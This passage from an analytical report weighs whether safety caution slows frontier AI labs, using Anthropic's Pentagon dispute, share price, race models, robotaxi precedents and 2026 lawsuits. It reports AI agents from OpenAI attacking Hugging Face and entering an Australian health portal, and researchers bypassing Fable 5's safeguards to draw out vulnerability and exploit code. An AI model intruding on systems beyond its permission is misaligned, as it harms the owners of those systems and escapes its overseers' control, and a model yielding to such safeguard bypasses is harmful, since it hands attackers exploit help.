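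Recruits who join a company for its principles may leave if they think it has abandoned those principles. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, and David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. Two departures are too few to show how common this is, and xAI, which has a much lower safety rating than either company, has also lost senior people.

The Race to the Top also bears on the selection claim. Amodei says its purpose is to make other companies copy good practices, not to build safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. If they do copy them, the labs differ less in caution, and the least careful one gains less time over the others. The careful lab also loses its recruiting advantage, because candidates can find the same practices elsewhere.

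### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei says Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. The delayed first release of Claude and the restricted release of Mythos are likely examples. He doesn't give a total, so outsiders can't compare it with what the company earned from its reputation.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives a rough indication of how much revenue stricter rules could cost. According to Fried, between 5% and 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking the company's policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think many of these customers were copying Claude's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. If so, cutting them off would also slow Anthropic's competitors,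 which would partly offset the lost revenue.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest case of Anthropic losing a customer over its principles is its dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The contract allowed many national security uses of Claude but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

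In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept this term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had also said in February he was directing all federal agencies to stop using them.

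Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court ruled largely for the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

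The lost contract was small, worth in total a little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic warned in its filing that some might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Total sales showed no sign of this, growing by 144% in the quarter after the designation, though they might have grown more without the dispute. Military contractors, which can't use Claude for Pentagon work, could also have left without much effect on the total.

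The dispute is imperfect evidence about safety and speed, because a lab can refuse to let a customer use its model for surveillance without delaying training or falling behind in research. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic with recruits or customers who agreed with it, but the sales figures also reflect the success of its coding products, so they can't be used to isolate such an effect.

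A reputation for principles can also drive customers away. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority opinion, which found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work. A buyer that wants full control of a model may prefer a developer with fewer scruples.

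### The share price after the November delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an $81 billion initial public offering, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the largest on record. Eleven days later the company announced that it was delaying pretraining, and its shares opened about 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

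The share price was already moving a lot before the company announced the delay, so its rise afterwards may not mean that investors were rewarding caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, and were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. They must therefore have closed at around $91.50 on the previous trading day, which means they had risen by at least 10% within days, before anyone outside the company knew about the delay.

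Other news could also explain the jump. Nolan reports that people in the industry spread rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, and Anthropic didn't confirm them, but investors may have taken them as a sign of a very powerful model. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Some investors may have liked the delay because it left more chips for paying customers.

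To learn how investors value caution, an economist would need to study many such announcements and subtract the same-day movements of similar shares. Even then, a higher share price speeds up research only if the company uses it to raise more money, and Anthropic had just raised a great deal.

Investors also can't easily punish Anthropic for being careful. Its founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of its directors. People who bought shares knew this, so they were at least willing to tolerate a company that is legally required to weigh the public benefit against profit.

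### Whether Anthropic counts as a cautious lab

This matters for the selection claim only if Anthropic is more cautious than its rivals, and many people who worry about AI no longer think it is cautious enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon was one of the speakers.

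Anthropic's filing gives the critics some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing. He concluded from the filing that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. A month later it did, to a limited extent, with its six-week delay and 14-day wait.

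If the critics are right, Anthropic's success isn't evidence that caution helps a company commercially. It could be an example of the selection claim, where a company relaxes its promises and then takes the lead, but the timing doesn't fit very well. Agent traffic took off with Opus 4.5, three months before Anthropic changed its policy. Knowing that a company broke a promise also doesn't tell us how much time it saved by doing so.

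Most of the criticism is about whether Anthropic's precautions are good enough for the danger, but the selection claim depends on how they compare with those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. A lab can be unsafe and still be more careful than all its competitors, and the safety ratings still favour Anthropic. The criticism that Anthropic is racing harder than others towards self-improving AI is more damaging to the claim, because a waiting period or better monitoring would cause the longest delay at that stage.

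Customers and recruits can reward a developer only for caution they can see. They read its policies, hear about contracts it refused and notice when its models behave well, but they learn little about how it monitors its own agents. A developer with a good reputation could therefore keep most of the commercial benefit while cutting the internal precautions that slow its research.

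## Regulatory and legal costs that arrive later

Customers can't punish a developer for dropping a precaution they never knew about, but a regulator that can demand documents might find out, and a court can make a company pay for harm years later. By the end of 2026, frontier developers faced lawsuits and investigations, and a government order had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. These penalties count against the selection claim only if they slow a careless developer before it reaches a dangerous capability.

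### When a penalty cancels a head start

A penalty can cancel the time a developer saved only if it is likely and large enough, falls on that developer and not its rivals, and comes before the race is over.

As an invented example, suppose cutting corners saves a lab half a month but carries a 20% chance that a regulator suspends its work for three months before the race ends. The expected delay from suspension is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months, so the lab finishes on average 0.1 months later than if it had been careful. A suspension after the race would not change when the lab finishes.

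The average does not reliably predict who wins, because four times out of five there is no suspension and the lab keeps its whole head start. The table applies the example to five otherwise equal labs with a two-month spread.

| What happens to the lab that cut corners | Its chance of being first |
|---|---|
| No penalty, or a penalty after the race | 26% |
| 20% chance of a three-month suspension before the finish | 22% |
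| Certain delay of 0.6 months before the finish | 19% |
| 20% chance that the suspension hits one of its rivals instead | 27% |
| Three-month suspension of all five labs | 26% |

A careful lab would have a 20% chance. The careless lab therefore still gains slightly from cutting corners, even though on average it loses more time to suspension than it saves. The risk of suspension would have to reach about 27% to remove the advantage. A small, certain delay protects careful rivals more than a rare, heavy penalty with the same average delay.

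Fines slow a lab only by reducing what it can spend. In Gan's formula for an 18-month race, losing about 8.5% of its compute for the whole period would make a lab arrive half a month later. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover. But even the maximum fine would delay a lab by only about three days if its revenue were steady and it spent all of that revenue on compute.

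A penalty after the race can still discourage labs from cutting corners, which would make them more similarly cautious, but it doesn't slow a lab that has decided to take the risk.

### The chance of being found out

Han and colleagues included a simple form of regulation in their race model. In every round, there is some chance that the public finds out about a team's unsafe work. Customers then reject its product, and the team earns nothing from the market that round, but it keeps its speed and its claim to the final prize.

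*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule in a later version of the model. The market is worth 4 units a round, precautions cost 1 and the final prize is 10,000. In a 100-round race against a safe team, an unsafe team moving at speed 1.5 earns an average of 150 units a round from the prize and at most 2.4 from the market. Even if the public caught it in every round, it would lose less than 2% of its earnings.

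The formulas for whether safe or unsafe play spreads in a short race don't include a team's chance of being caught. Han and colleagues also considered a harsher rule, under which a team that is caught loses its market income in all later rounds, and the result for short races was the same.

Detection matters much more in a race of a million rounds, where the prize is worth almost nothing per round. Ignoring setbacks, an unsafe team that is never caught earns about 2.4 units a round, while its safe rival earns 0.6. If the chance of being caught is about 38%, the two teams earn the same, partly because the safe team gets the whole market whenever the public rejects the unsafe team's product.

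Detection also changes which behaviour is better for everyone in a long race. Two safe teams each earn 1 unit per round after paying for precautions. Two unsafe teams each earn 2, minus what they lose to setbacks and to rounds in which the public catches both. Without detection, safe play is better for both teams when the risk of a setback exceeds 50%. A 50% chance of detection lowers that threshold to 33%. When the chance of detection is above about 71%, safe play is better whatever the risk of a setback.

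But an unsafe team still finishes a long race in two-thirds of the time a safe team takes. Detection discourages other teams from copying it but doesn't slow it down. A penalty can change who finishes first only if it reduces the offender's speed, as punishment does in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In that paper's model, a team can slow an unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed. In one version, the rival loses 1 unit of speed and the punisher loses 0.3. If the rival would otherwise have moved at 1.5 and the punisher at 1, they now move at 0.5 and 0.7, so the safe team is faster. In another version, the punisher also loses 1 unit, which would bring it to a halt.

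### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Developers of self-driving cars offer the fullest precedent, because regulators have stopped some of them in the middle of a race.

In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each of its test cars from two to one. On 18 March 2018 one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The company stopped all its road tests after the crash and returned to public roads nine months later, again with two people in each car. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

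Cruise, which General Motors controlled, got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, 14 months before Waymo did. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented safety information. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

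| Lapse or accident | Consequence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Uber removes the second operator, autumn 2017 | Fatal crash and end of road tests | About 5 months |
| Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 | Arizona's governor suspends its tests | 8 days |
| Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 | Uber agrees to sell the unit | Almost 33 months |
| Cruise's crash, October 2023 | California suspends its driverless permits | 22 days |
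| Cruise's crash, October 2023 | Cruise accepts a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report | 13 months |
| Cruise's crash, October 2023 | GM ends the robotaxi business | 14 months |

Courts can take much longer. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The crash had happened more than six years earlier.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took until 2020 to open a driverless service to the general public, in Phoenix. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Uber no longer develops self-driving cars and now sells rides in Waymo's vehicles.

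The penalty at Cruise met every condition. It came quickly, it hit the company at fault while the race was still on, and by the time GM gave up on Cruise it had lasted about as long as Cruise's head start in San Francisco. Waymo's success is weaker evidence that caution helps, because Waymo started several years before Cruise and Uber and had Google's money. Argo AI, another developer, had no comparable accident but closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Much of Cruise's trouble came from what it had told regulators about the crash. A company whose cars drove just as badly but that reported the crash fully might have got its permits back.

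Such a penalty is less likely to work in frontier AI. A robotaxi company has to develop its product on public roads, so a state that suspends its permit also stops much of its learning. US law doesn't require a frontier lab to get a permit before it trains a model, and an order against a released model doesn't stop the next training run. Car crashes are also hard to miss, while AI developers are sometimes the only ones who know about an accident. Finally, Waymo could let Cruise go first and overtake it later, but a careful lab couldn't count on catching up if the first lab to automate AI research pulled away from everyone else.

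### Lawsuits and investigations up to December 2026

The table shows how long governments and plaintiffs took to respond to some of the best-known cases.

| Event | First major consequence | Time between them | Known effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after a week of tests, May 2024 | Lawsuit by the Raine family | 15 months | None |
| Grok produces sexualised images of real people, late December 2025 | Indonesia and Malaysia block it | About 2 weeks | None |
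| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | US subpoenas covering safety incidents | About 3 months | None |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal, June 2026 | Australia announces plans for a regulator | Nearly 5 months | None |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export controls | 3 days | Foreign employees lose access to the models |

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits that also accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too early. OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT by the time of the first suit, so even a quick verdict would have come too late to affect GPT-4o's launch.

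Character.AI, a smaller company, faced a similar case. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it after leaving Google, where they had worked on an unreleased chatbot. The death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user in February 2024 led to the case, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the user's mother almost two years later, in January 2026.

Governments acted faster over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the last days of December 2025, people on X began using it in large numbers to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and British, Californian and EU authorities then opened investigations before the end of January. xAI restricted the feature in mid-January, and Indonesia and Malaysia soon lifted their blocks. The response affected a developer with one of the worst safety ratings, but it only kept some users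 away from a product, and xAI could keep training models throughout.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, started looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the investigation became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed two weeks later that it had subpoenaed both companies.

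*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name them. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. So far the known burden is mostly work for lawyers and executives, and training runs don't have to wait for them.

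An investigation that starts from disclosed accidents can also burden a fairly open developer more than a secretive, more careless one, because a lab that never searched its own records for break-ins would have less to hand over.

An OpenAI agent accessed files in an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI revealed this only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could criminally charge the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

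On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One recommendation was to consider requiring developers to report safety incidents within a fixed time, and the review also covered options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

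The new laws are due to start in 2027, at least six months after the intrusion. They would apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, so OpenAI's rivals would have to follow them too. Australia could bar a careless developer from the Australian market, but it has little power over training that takes place in the United States.

### Why the US government stopped Fable 5

The quickest penalty of 2026 was also the most disruptive to a leading lab's work. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access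 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. The officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when it did not.

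One source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. This account is the main evidence that carelessness played a part.

The evidence on the other side is stronger, although much of it comes from Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, took part in thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, although it knew this would put some customers off.

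The flaw seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

The model's capability explains the order better than carelessness does. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Politics may have mattered too, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The law firm Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security.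 On this evidence, carelessness mattered little, except perhaps in how Anthropic responded to the officials' first request.

A less careful lab with a weaker model would not have been subject to the order. Such restrictions slow whichever lab is ahead and give the others time to catch up, so they count against the selection claim only when the leading lab is the careless one.

Because the order covered employees, it could slow research as well as sales. Suppose the model doubled the speed of research, and a third of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals who lost access to the model for the full 19 days (the doubling and the one-third are invented figures). The company would have lost about three days of progress.

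The terms of the model's return could be a bigger burden in the long run. According to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. It also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The filter made the product slightly worse for customers, although by Anthropic's account the flaw it addresses gave attackers nothing new.

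### Penalties that fall on everyone

In June the administration also pushed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved users, then lifted the limit in early July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as parts of one system, in which developers need the government's approval even though the official programme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress similarly describes the system as de facto licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary because the government acted only after the release.

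If every lab has to wait equally long at the same point, they still arrive in the same order. In the report's first illustration, a careless developer arrived in month 22 and a careful one in month 24. If a regulator suspends both for three months before then, they arrive in months 25 and 27. The suspension postpones the danger, which may be valuable, but the careless developer is still two months ahead.

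A pause that starts on a fixed date can even help the careless developer. If the regulator stops all work for three months from the start of month 23, when the careless developer already has the capability, the careful developer doesn't reach it until month 27, and the gap between them grows from two months to five.

A common standard, unlike a common delay, would remove the careless developer's lead. Suppose the law required everyone to do the two months of safety work that the careless developer had skipped. The careful developer would lose no time, because it was already doing that work, and both would reach the capability in month 24. For this to work, a regulator would have to check compliance before then, and the rule would have to cover whatever delays training, such as security work or waiting periods, and not just tests before a release.

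Developers might agree on such a standard themselves, but this carries its own legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

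The companies have to pay to defend the suit even if it fails, and their lawyers may advise them to say less about slowing down. A lab that kept going and never called for a pause would give such plaintiffs no statements to quote.
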